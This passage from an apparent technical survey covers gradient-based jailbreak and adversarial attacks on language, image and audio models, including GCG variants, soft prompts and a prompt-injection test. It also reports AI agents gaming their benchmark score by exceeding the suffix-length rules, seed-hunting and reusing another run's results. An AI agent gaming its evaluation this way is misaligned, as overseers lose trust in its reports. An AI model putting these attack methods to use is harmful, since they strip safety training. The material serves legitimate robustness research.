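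Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) considers swaps at every position in the suffix at each step. Zou and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt, but it made a large difference. They tested whether each method could make two open-weight chat models from 2023 output exact strings averaging 16 tokens, with both methods testing the same number of swaps per step. With Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. This is probably because only a few positions offer a good swap at each step, and AutoPrompt benefits only if it happens to choose one of them.

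Nobody had made this small change earlier, and Zou and colleagues suspect this was because researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where the main challenge was to preserve the meaning of the original text. A string of gibberish shows little about a classifier, but it matters much more if it makes a chatbot do something its developer trained it to refuse.

### One step of GCG

In its standard configuration, GCG optimises a suffix of 20 tokens for up to 500 steps. Each step goes as follows:

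1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives 20 × 32,000 gradient entries.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose entries are most negative. These should lower the loss most, and they amount to 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of the swaps at random, by picking a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run all 512 altered prompts through the model and record the actual token-forcing loss of each.
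5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

The published algorithm moves to the best of the sampled suffixes even if it is worse than the current one, so the loss can occasionally go up.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of six words: "sky", "lamp", "seven", "brew", "cup" and "tea". The searcher wants the next word to be "tea" and starts with the suffix "sky lamp", which gives a loss of 3.0, or a probability of 5%. In the first position the gradient entry is 0.5 for "sky" and −1.4 for "brew". Swapping them should therefore change the loss by −1.4 − 0.5 = −1.9. The searcher shortlists two words per position, samples three of the resulting four swaps and tests them:

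| New suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss measured |
|---|---|---|
| brew lamp | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| sky cup | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| sky brew | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The search keeps "sky cup", which raises the probability of "tea" to 25%. Relying on the gradient alone would have led to "brew lamp", which raises the probability much less. The gradient also predicted that the third swap would raise the probability, but it lowered it.

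### Why the estimate is poor

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current token. The estimate extends that slope in a straight line to the new one:

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v)\approx\mathcal{L}(e_i)+\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v-e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of its replacement. The formula works well if the two are close together. But the smallest change a searcher can make to a text is a whole token, and its embedding may be a long way off.

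Suppose that, in the toy example, the loss between "sky" and "brew" follows the curve $3-1.9s+1.5s^2$, where $s$ runs from 0 at "sky" to 1 at "brew". The linear estimate from the gradient at "sky" includes only the first two terms. At $s=0.03$, the missing term is about 0.001, which an image attack making such small changes could ignore. At $s=1$ it is 1.5, which is why the loss was 2.6 instead of the predicted 1.1. The model was also never trained on the mixtures between the two words, so there is little reason to expect the loss to be predictable there.

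The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. Two swaps that each lower the loss may cancel out when made together, because the effect of each token depends on the others. HotFlip's beam search recomputes the gradient after each swap for this reason, and GCG makes only one swap per step. GCG needs the gradient only to produce a shortlist that is better than a random one, and some successful searches use no gradient.

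### Mixtures of tokens

A second family of methods searches over mixtures of tokens. Each position holds a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. This makes small steps possible, and ordinary gradient descent can change all 20 positions at once. The searcher then has to turn the result back into text by rounding each mixture to a single token, normally the one with the largest weight.

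The earliest of these methods, GBDA, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). It searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. To keep everything differentiable, it draws soft samples from that distribution:

$$\tilde\pi_j=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_v\exp\big((\Theta_v+g_v)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\Theta_j$ is the learned score of token $j$, $g_j$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token. GBDA was built to fool text classifiers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that GBDA's loss penalises unnatural text and drift from the original meaning.

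GBDA did badly against chat models. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it never made a model output a target string exactly, and neither did PEZ, a related method that rounds its continuous vectors before every evaluation. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that although each of GBDA's soft samples may be close to a single token, nothing pushes the underlying distribution to concentrate on one.

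One method adapts projected gradient descent to text by treating each position as a weighted mixture of tokens. After each gradient step, a first projection makes the weights non-negative and sum to one again, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. A second projection limits how spread out the weights $p_j$ are, measured by the Gini index, $1-\sum_j p_j^2$. A mixture of 0.6 "cup", 0.3 "brew" and 0.1 "lamp" has an index of 0.54, a mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.18, and a single token has zero. The search then rounds the mixture to actual tokens, measures the loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. On one prompt, the two projections narrowed the options from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

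After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, Geisler and colleagues' method had a success rate of 87%, against 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Their timing makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, because they ran 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them. They attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to how they represent mixtures. Adding the second projection lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference within the margin of error.

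Rounding can undo much of what the search has achieved. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded at the end, because the best mixtures were usually spread over many tokens. If the largest weight is 0.2, rounding discards 80% of what the model was responding to. Their method, ADC, therefore tightens the limit as the search progresses. At each step it allows about

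$$S=\exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still gets wrong})$$

tokens per position. With ten target tokens wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. With two wrong it is about 7, and with none wrong each position must hold a single token. ADC can therefore explore freely while it is far from the target and has little left to lose when it finally rounds. It also avoids the usual trick of producing the weights with a softmax, the function that converts raw scores into probabilities. A token whose softmax weight is near zero has a gradient near zero as well, so the search could hardly ever bring it back.

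Even correct rounding can produce a suffix whose tokens cannot be reproduced by typing it. A search may choose the tokens "tea" and "pot" side by side, but when they are converted to text, the tokenizer may encode "teapot" as one token with a different effect on the model. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by converting the rounded tokens to text and back during the search. GCG can have the same problem because it also works on tokens.

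Whether mixtures beat swaps depends on the comparison. Hu and colleagues reported that ADC outperformed GCG on three models with slightly less computation, and that it succeeded 26.5% of the time against a model trained to resist such attacks, where earlier token searches had scored close to zero. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published methods, each with the same computing budget, on forcing five models to output random ten-token strings. Average losses were nearly equal, at 4.43 for GCG, 4.44 for projected gradient descent and 4.47 for ADC, but results on individual models differed widely. ADC did better than GCG on Gemma-2-2B, with a loss of 0.27 against 1.78, and worse on Llama-2-7B, with 6.63 against 4.15.

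### Fixing the weak points

Much of the work since 2023 keeps GCG's basic loop and fixes one part of it. Several fixes concern the direction of the step. GCG scores each token by multiplying the distance to its embedding by the cosine of the angle between the direction to that embedding and the downhill direction. A token at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2 and beats a token at distance 1.2 with a cosine of 0.9, which scores 1.08. The first token is poorly aligned with the downhill direction and far away, where the linear estimate is least reliable. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first discards tokens that lie in the wrong direction, then considers the distance to each remaining one.

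TAO-Attack had a 100% success rate on three chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GCG had 54%. But Xu and colleagues also changed the loss, so the result doesn't show how much the new ranking rule contributed. *Claudini* is a cleaner test because it removed everything specific to jailbreaking and gave every method the same plain loss. The ranking rule alone still reduced the average loss from 4.43 to 3.26.

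Other methods try to get a better gradient. MAC uses a running average of the gradient over recent steps, so a single noisy gradient matters less. LSGM relies on the way each layer of a language model adds its output to its input. It scales down the gradient that comes through the layer's own computation, which gives more weight to the part that passes straight through. The best of the 33 methods without further tuning used LSGM.

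GCG also commits to a single suffix at every step, so an early choice can leave it with no good swaps. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for one suffix that would work on many requests. They replaced one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, keeping the total number of steps the same. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Restarts account for only part of the gain, because the method also favours suffixes that do well on the hardest requests. When it used this preference only to choose which runs to continue, the success rate was 55.0%. ADC also uses restarts, running 16 searches side by side.

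Nearly all of this work puts the optimised tokens at the end of the prompt, mostly out of habit. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens at the beginning instead. The success rate rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B, so neither position is better in general. They also tested finished strings at the other end of the prompt. For strings optimised at the beginning on Vicuna-7B, the success rate rose from 83% to 99% when a string counted as successful if it worked in either position. Part of any such increase comes from having two tries, but a tester who checks only one position will still miss some successful attacks.

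GCG also takes a lot of compute. Hu and colleagues count about 257,000 passes through the model in a full run. Only 500 of these compute gradients, so almost all of the compute goes to testing swaps. Probe Sampling reduces this by having a much smaller model screen the candidates first. The mixture methods take smaller steps, each of which needs a new gradient but tests only one rounded text. ADC's 16 searches of 5,000 steps take 240,000 passes altogether. In a timing experiment by Geisler and colleagues, projected gradient descent made 28.2 updates a second and GCG made 0.3, which suggests that one GCG update is equivalent to a great many small ones.

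The table gives average losses from *Claudini* on random targets, where lower is better.

| Method | Main idea | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Shortlist and test swaps at one position | 9.24 |
| Universal triggers | Beam search across positions | 8.23 |
| ARCA | Average several gradient estimates | 7.11 |
| ADC | Mixtures that gradually narrow | 4.47 |
| Projected gradient descent | Mixtures with a limit on spread | 4.44 |
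| GCG | Test swaps at all positions | 4.43 |
| Probe Sampling | Screen swaps with a small model | 4.10 |
| MAC | Running average of gradients | 3.85 |
| TAO-Attack (ranking rule only) | Direction before distance | 3.26 |
| GCG variant with LSGM | Reweight the gradient between layers | 3.23 |

Some of the 33 methods depend on features that the researchers removed, so a method that scores poorly here may still be useful for jailbreaking. The ranking does show that GCG was a real advance over its predecessors as an optimiser, and that later fixes have brought smaller gains.

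### Agents that write the search

*Claudini* makes this comparison to give AI agents a starting point for inventing better algorithms. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote programs that search for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself. It had the code and results of all 33 methods, along with a script that tested any new method under a fixed computing budget. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it on a cluster of graphics processors and used the outcome to plan the next one.

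Each target was a deliberately meaningless string of ten random tokens, and the optimiser could choose 15 tokens of input, with no other text in the prompt. Random strings leave little room for tricks based on the target's meaning, so a lower loss should reflect a better search. The agent ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as its progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best existing methods, running 100 trials for each with Optuna, a standard automatic tuning program.

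On new random targets and five models, two of which the agent had never used, the agent's best methods had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from the literature. Most of this lead came from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's top method had a loss of 0.27, against 2.24. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG had a loss of 3.05, while the agent's two best methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, even though the agent had spent 44 of its experiments on that model. The agent had worked with a wider range of models than the tuning program, which used only Qwen-2.5-7B.

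A tougher test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The researchers placed an injected instruction in 50 harmless documents and used each algorithm to find a 20-token suffix that would make the model answer with only the word "Hacked". Claude's best method succeeded every time, and the best of the tuned methods succeeded 82% of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, Claude's best method reached 84%, and one written by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%.

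Only the algorithms carried over from the random strings. Each searched for new suffixes on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to its weights and gradients. The researchers also fed the suffixes in directly as tokens, so some might change if an attacker had to type them as text. In a separate experiment, the agents' methods also outperformed the existing ones against an open-weight safety model.

*Claudini* presents these results as a way to automate adaptive attacks, and argues that any new defence should have to survive one. Six years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The Meta-SecAlign result doesn't quite contradict that, because the agent succeeded by building a stronger general-purpose optimiser, without studying the defence. For a defence with an unusual mechanism, a person or an agent would still have to work out what to optimise.

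Very little in the winning algorithms was new. Claude's sixth version combined ADC with LSGM and already outperformed every tuned method. The version with the lowest training loss came from merging the sixth with another variant of ADC and adjusting the settings 46 times. Kimi K2.6 independently combined the same two methods. The few original ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as randomly replacing some tokens. Claude's best training loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when the researchers supplied only GCG, although it could still search the internet. The researchers think their set-up may have limited the agents, because every idea had to be tested as a complete attack run.

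The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the search. In one run, Claude stopped making real progress after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried random seeds until it found a lucky one, and started new runs from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the gains didn't carry over to new targets. An agent using GPT-5.5 looked at solutions from a Claude run that was sharing its processors and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped it and rewound the run.

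GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input had room for 15 tokens and the target had ten, so the agent copied the target into the starting input, where the model could repeat it. This broke no rule, and the loss on new targets was 0.04, lower than any other agent achieved on that model. The researchers left the result out of the main comparison and told the agent to stop. When they tried the same method on Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned methods from the literature.

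## Images, audio and embeddings as inputs to generative models

Language models are harder to attack than image classifiers because the searcher can't change text gradually and usually wants a whole response instead of one label. Generative models that accept images or audio let researchers study these difficulties separately. They write text like any other language model, but the searcher can change a pixel or a sound wave by a tiny amount. With white-box access, searches over such inputs almost always force the model to produce a chosen phrase, but they less reliably produce the behaviour that the phrase stands for.

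### Four combinations of input and outcome

| | One label | A whole response |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous input** | Image classifiers: easy to search | Models that read images, audio or raw embeddings: easy for a fixed phrase, less certain for a behaviour |
| **Discrete input** | Text classifiers: harder, because the searcher must swap letters or words and keep the meaning | Text prompts for chat models: hardest, with a slow search and an uncertain score |

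Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the strings it could output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion classes for two-token strings alone. In this framing, forcing the model to output a fixed string is a targeted attack on one class, while an extended behaviour covers many classes at once.

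Fort also compared attacks on tokens with attacks on activations, the vectors that the model converts tokens into. On a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to swap about eight input tokens to control one output token, but had to change only 1/24 of one token's activation vector for the same effect. Activations therefore gave about 190 times as much control per token. But choosing a token sets only about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers has 8,192, and Fort concluded that the two kinds of input give similar control per bit. If so, text is hard to search partly because a short prompt contains few bits, and not only because gradients are a poor guide to token swaps. Fort used a simple greedy search over tokens, so a better search might need fewer than eight.

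The difference in the number of possible inputs is even larger for images. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated it for MiniGPT-4, an early open model in which an image takes up 32 token positions. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images of the size it accepts, compared with $10^{128}$ possible 32-word texts from a 10,000-word dictionary.

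### From pixels to the next token

Most open models that accept images have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts these into vectors of the same size as token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's words. The visual vectors need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, and the model never rounds them to the nearest token embedding.

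This makes the whole path from pixel to output differentiable. If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector and $v=P(E(x))$ the visual vectors, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=J_E^{\top}\,J_P^{\top}\,\nabla_v\mathcal{L},$$

where $J_E$ and $J_P$ are tables of derivatives for the encoder and the projector. The backward pass starts on the right. It works out how the loss depends on each visual vector, converts that into a dependence on the encoder's output, and finally into one number per pixel value. Every stage has to be differentiable, including any resizing of the image, so Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, rewrote that step for each model they attacked.

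The searcher can then use projected gradient descent, with the token-forcing loss in place of the classifier's:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x[-\log p(t_{1:T}\mid x^{k},q)]\big)\Big).$$

Here $q$ is the user's question and $t$ is the target string. If the image is a photograph of a kettle, the question is "What is this?" and the target is "This is a teapot", each step changes every pixel a little to make the target more likely. A step takes one forward and one backward pass, far fewer passes than a step of GCG.

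### When any image will do

Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot has no correct label to preserve, so they can drop the limit $\varepsilon$ and upload an image that looks like coloured static. Pixel values must still stay between 0 and 255. Qi and colleagues tried both versions, starting either from a photograph of a panda with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ or from random noise with no such limit.

The limit on how much the image can change matters again when someone else has to accept the image. In a prompt injection, an honest user uploads the image and would probably notice if it looked like static. The limit also matters when the attacker wants the model to misdescribe a picture, because the description is only wrong if the picture still shows the same thing.

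Even an attack with no limit on how much it changes an image must still work after the image is saved as a file. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found that rounding pixels to 256 levels could make an attack fail. They added a little random noise to the image at every step, which pushed the search towards images that still worked after rounding.

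### Images against text in 2023

Carlini and colleagues compared text and image inputs when text search methods were still weak. For text, they used two search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to choose 30 tokens in a user's message that would make a model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training. On Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

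Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were poor. To find out which, the researchers tested the searches on GPT-2, using problems that brute force had already solved. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million short token sequences in front of each, and recorded the next token the model produced. The searches then had to find a sequence that made the model produce the least likely of these tokens. For example, the model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the preceding text is "The first name [". A perfect search would have scored 100%, but ARCA scored 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they scored only 30.6% and 9.5%.

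For images, Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, with no limit on how much the image could change. They attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, and made the models produce the toxic phrase every time. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both use Vicuna as their language model, so Vicuna's resistance to text attacks did little to predict how it would respond to other inputs. The amount of change needed also varied with the model's design, with LLaVA needing about a third as much as the next most fragile model.

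They conjectured that a better text search would have similar success, and GCG appeared the following month. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) cites success rates for GCG of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, and some later variants have reached 100% on both. On models of that generation, the remaining advantage of images is mostly that the search takes less computation. When Qi and colleagues ran a text search for the same objective, using the method from *AutoPrompt*, it took about 12 times as much computation as the image search.

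### Images that the model converts into tokens

Attackers lose this advantage against models that convert images into discrete tokens. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, encodes an image as 1,024 vectors and rounds each to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so no gradient reaches the pixels. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, replaced the rounding with a small network trained to imitate it, much as earlier attackers had worked around JPEG compression when targeting classifiers.

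The optimised images jailbroke Chameleon on 71.3% of test requests, compared with 63.8% for GCG, and each successful image took about a third as much computation as a GCG success. But the model still contained the substitute network during these tests. With the real rounding restored, the success rate fell to 47.5%, below GCG's. The attacks on JPEG defences had avoided this problem by approximating only the gradient.

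The choice of target phrase mattered even more than the rounding. The success rate was 13.8% when the target was just "Sure", compared with 71.3% for longer openings that restated the request.

### Soft prompts

A searcher who has the weights can skip the encoder and optimise embeddings directly. This is called a soft prompt, and it grew out of a cheap alternative to fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors and leaving the weights alone. Schwinn and colleagues appended such vectors to the embeddings $e$ of a request and updated them all at once:

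$$e_{adv}^{k+1}=e_{adv}^{k}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(F(e\,\Vert\,e_{adv}^{k}),\,t)\big),$$

where $F$ is the model, $t$ is an affirmative target response and $\Vert$ joins the two lists of vectors. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move.

Embedding attacks nearly always succeed because the searcher never has to swap tokens or round vectors to them. Each soft token in a model the size of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers that the searcher can set freely. The model produced an affirmative response after nine steps on average. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised separate vectors for each request, they succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on every model they tested. They used a generous measure, counting an attack as successful if any response during the search contained no refusal phrase. In one case the rate was 68.5% when they judged only the first affirmative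 response.

They also tried soft prompts on a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. This version answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best soft prompts raised its score to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any of several attempts was right. Sampling 100 answers to each question with no optimised input reached 27.8%, so most of the knowledge could be recovered without soft prompts.

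Users can't type a soft prompt into an ordinary chat window, because text can only produce the embeddings in the model's fixed table. The attack is available only to people who control the model's internals, and they could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues found that soft prompts needed fewer resources. A single set of vectors had an 88.8% success rate on unseen requests after 30 steps, while fine-tuning took 50 steps and about four times the memory.

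An image is the closest thing to a soft prompt that an ordinary user can submit. Its visual vectors also lie between tokens, though the search can only reach vectors the encoder can produce. Fort points out another route in systems that retrieve documents and insert them as vectors instead of text, where whoever runs the retrieval would control those vectors.

### Recent models, and the gap between phrase and behaviour

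White-box image attacks have continued to work on newer open models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 such models, optimising each image to make whole harmful responses likely. The images always jailbroke the models they were optimised on, in fewer than 500 steps, but rarely worked on others. Neither safety training nor attacking eight models at once with the same image noticeably changed the number of steps.

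Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised one image per model and tested it on requests from SafeBench, a set of harmful questions. In one version the target was always the same short affirmative phrase, and in the other they drew it at random from a list. They used a separate safety model to judge the responses.

| Model | No attack | One fixed phrase | Varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
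| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

They report that images optimised for the fixed phrase consistently made models begin their responses with it, even on new requests. The judge still rated most of the responses safe. The search had optimised the loss successfully, but the loss was a poor proxy for unsafe behaviour.

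Phi-3.5-Vision was the easiest of the four to jailbreak with varied phrases, but it looks very robust in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. That 2026 study tested attacks meant to make models describe one object as another, such as a tank as an ambulance. The attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. The two experiments had different goals and set-ups, so a model's resistance to one kind of image attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

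The same gap appears with audio. A model that accepts speech converts the waveform into vectors through an audio encoder, and the searcher adds a small disturbance to the recording. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, tested this on 100 spoken requests. Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion parameters, complied with none of the unaltered recordings. An earlier attack removed the usual refusal openings from every response, but a judge model rated only 42% as complying. Fang and colleagues raised this to 87% by using an opening phrase in the model's own style, penalising the model for stopping straight after it, and continuing the search until the phrase was very likely. When they stopped the search at a probability of about 0.7 per token instead of 0.9, 92% of responses still avoided a refusal opening but only 32% complied.

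Audio inputs can also be discrete. SpeechGPT converts speech into units from a fixed set, and *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) searched over these units using loss values but not gradients.

Changing a model's answer is also much easier than controlling it. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) used altered photographs to try to plant messages, such as a web address, in the answers of four open models. The photographs changed 66.4% of answers, but only 50 of 6,615 contained anything related to the message. This understates what a direct attack could do, because the method first optimised a separate image and then used another network to transfer its effect to ordinary photographs, which lost much of the detail. One model, BLIP-2, showed no change, but *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that a different method of altering images nearly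 doubled harmful responses in tests that included BLIP-2.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the score. They tried to make Qwen3-VL see one object as another, for example a dog as a cat, and counted a success only if, in answer to separate questions, the model named the cat, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. Forcing a fixed description in answer to one question worked well for that question, but the model often still reported the dog when asked about it. The strict success rate was about 24% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and hardly rose at 16/255.

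They then changed the objective and left the rest of the threat model alone. Instead of forcing any words, they made each visual vector of the dog picture resemble the vector at the same position in a cat picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(v_i(x),\,v_i(x_{\text{cat}})\big).$$

Qwen3-VL receives four sets of visual vectors, and the full loss averages over them. The success rate rose to 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. This objective suits tasks where the searcher has a target image, but most of the behaviours that safety training is meant to prevent have no equivalent image.

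## From a fixed opening phrase to a whole behaviour

A chatbot that has learned to refuse limericks could still write one in many ways. It might open with "Sure", a title or the first line of the poem. It might also say "Sure" and then write something other than a limerick. An attack on a classifier can directly measure how likely the wrong label is, but an attack on the chatbot needs a score that rises whenever limericks of any kind become more likely. Most searches have instead used the probability of one affirmative prefix, and much of the work since 2024 tries to replace it with a score closer to the behaviour itself.

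### Why one phrase could stand for many responses

Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all responses that count as the behaviour. Ideally the searcher would look for the prompt $x$ that minimises

$$-\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}p(y\mid x).$$

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) call this the oracle objective in *AdvPrefix*. The sum is the probability that the model produces any response in the set, which is what the searcher cares about. Nobody can compute it because the set is far too large to list.

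The probability of an opening phrase $t$ is also a sum over a huge set of responses, but one forward pass is enough to calculate it:

$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(t\,c\mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation. Forcing the phrase therefore raises the total probability of all responses that begin with it, without fixing what comes next. The searcher hopes that most of them are limericks. This is a reasonable hope, since a language model continues the text it has so far, and an apology is an odd continuation of "Sure, here is a limerick". On older chat models it mostly worked. Zhu and colleagues note that those models tended either to refuse outright or to comply.

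The phrase is a poor stand-in for the behaviour when the two sets of responses overlap only a little. Suppose one prompt makes the chatbot say "Sure, here is a limerick" 60% of the time, but a limerick follows the phrase in only one case out of twenty. A second prompt produces the phrase 1% of the time, but half of all responses to it are limericks that open some other way. The second prompt is a much better attack, but the search would discard it because its token-forcing loss is 4.6, against 0.5 for the first.

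### Saying the phrase without doing the task

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues, reports a real case of the first kind. They used GCG to attack Gemma 1.1 7B, a small chat model from Google, and found a suffix that gave the affirmative phrase a probability of more than 60%, close to the best result the loss allows. The model then completed its response harmlessly, in a tone the researchers describe as almost mocking.

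Zhu and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran GCG with the usual phrase on four chat models and sorted the failures into three kinds. In a refusal the model declines outright. An incomplete response stops before it gets to the content, and an unfaithful one is off-topic, vague or unrealistic. (In one unfaithful response, the model took the word "plant" in a dangerous request literally and gave gardening advice.)

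| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The search succeeded at similar rates against Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but it failed for very different reasons. Llama-2 usually still refused, while Gemma-2 almost never refused but produced almost nothing useful.

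A better optimiser would not have helped much. When the researchers compared attacks by their final loss, those with a lower loss had fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful responses, and more than 80% still failed. The researchers also tried prefilling, which means writing the phrase directly into the start of the model's response and is equivalent to a loss of zero. This eliminated refusals but hardly changed the success rate. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens, which gives the search more options, left the success rates on the three newer models between 9.5% and 16.5%.

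The phrase can also be needlessly hard to produce. Llama-3 tends to start with "Here" and rarely says "Sure", so a search for "Sure, here is" spends effort on a word unrelated to the behaviour. Removing that word from the target lowered the final loss and raised the success rate. Some successful responses in Geisler and colleagues' experiments began with a refusal and then gave the answer, and a score based on the opening phrase does not reward those.

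Zhu and colleagues suspect that some developers train newer models to avoid the standard opening phrase, or to correct course after producing it. Such a model could resist standard attacks but remain vulnerable to others, so testing with the standard phrase would overestimate its robustness.

### Choosing a better phrase

The simplest fix keeps the token-forcing loss but chooses the phrase more carefully. AdvPrefix looks for phrases that the model is fairly likely to generate and that lead to the full behaviour once generated. The candidates come from uncensored models, which others have fine-tuned to stop refusing. For each candidate, the method prefills the target model's response with the phrase, samples 25 completions and uses a judge model to count the successes. It also measures the phrase's loss before any optimisation. The two criteria often conflict, because a long and specific phrase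 is more likely to lead to the full behaviour but less likely to be generated, so the method ranks candidates by a weighted sum of the two.

It can also aim at several phrases at once, with the loss

$$-\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}p(t\mid x)$$

for a small set of phrases $\mathcal{T}$. The order of the logarithm and the sum matters. Suppose the limerick chatbot opens with "Here is a limerick" 90% of the time and with "A limerick for you" 1% of the time. The combined probability is 0.91 and the loss is 0.09, so the search is nearly finished. Averaging the two separate losses would give 2.36, and the search would go on trying to make the second phrase more common although the first already does the job.

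Replacing the standard phrase with one selected phrase, and changing nothing else, raised GCG's success rate from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma-2. Using four phrases instead of one raised the rate on Llama-3.1 from 45.0% to 60.0% but made little difference elsewhere. Longer suffixes now helped too, and the rate on Llama-3 reached 69.7% with 40 tokens. It reached 79.5% when GCG generated the whole prompt instead of adding to a fixed request.

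Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the phrases and to score the attacks, which could inflate the method's results, although they report similar relative gains with three other judges. The better phrases also still specify only the opening of a response, and on Gemma-2, 35% of responses were unfaithful.

The fixed phrase has not gone away. Xiao and colleagues, whose restart method from September 2026 came up earlier, still optimise towards one.

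### Changing the target during the search

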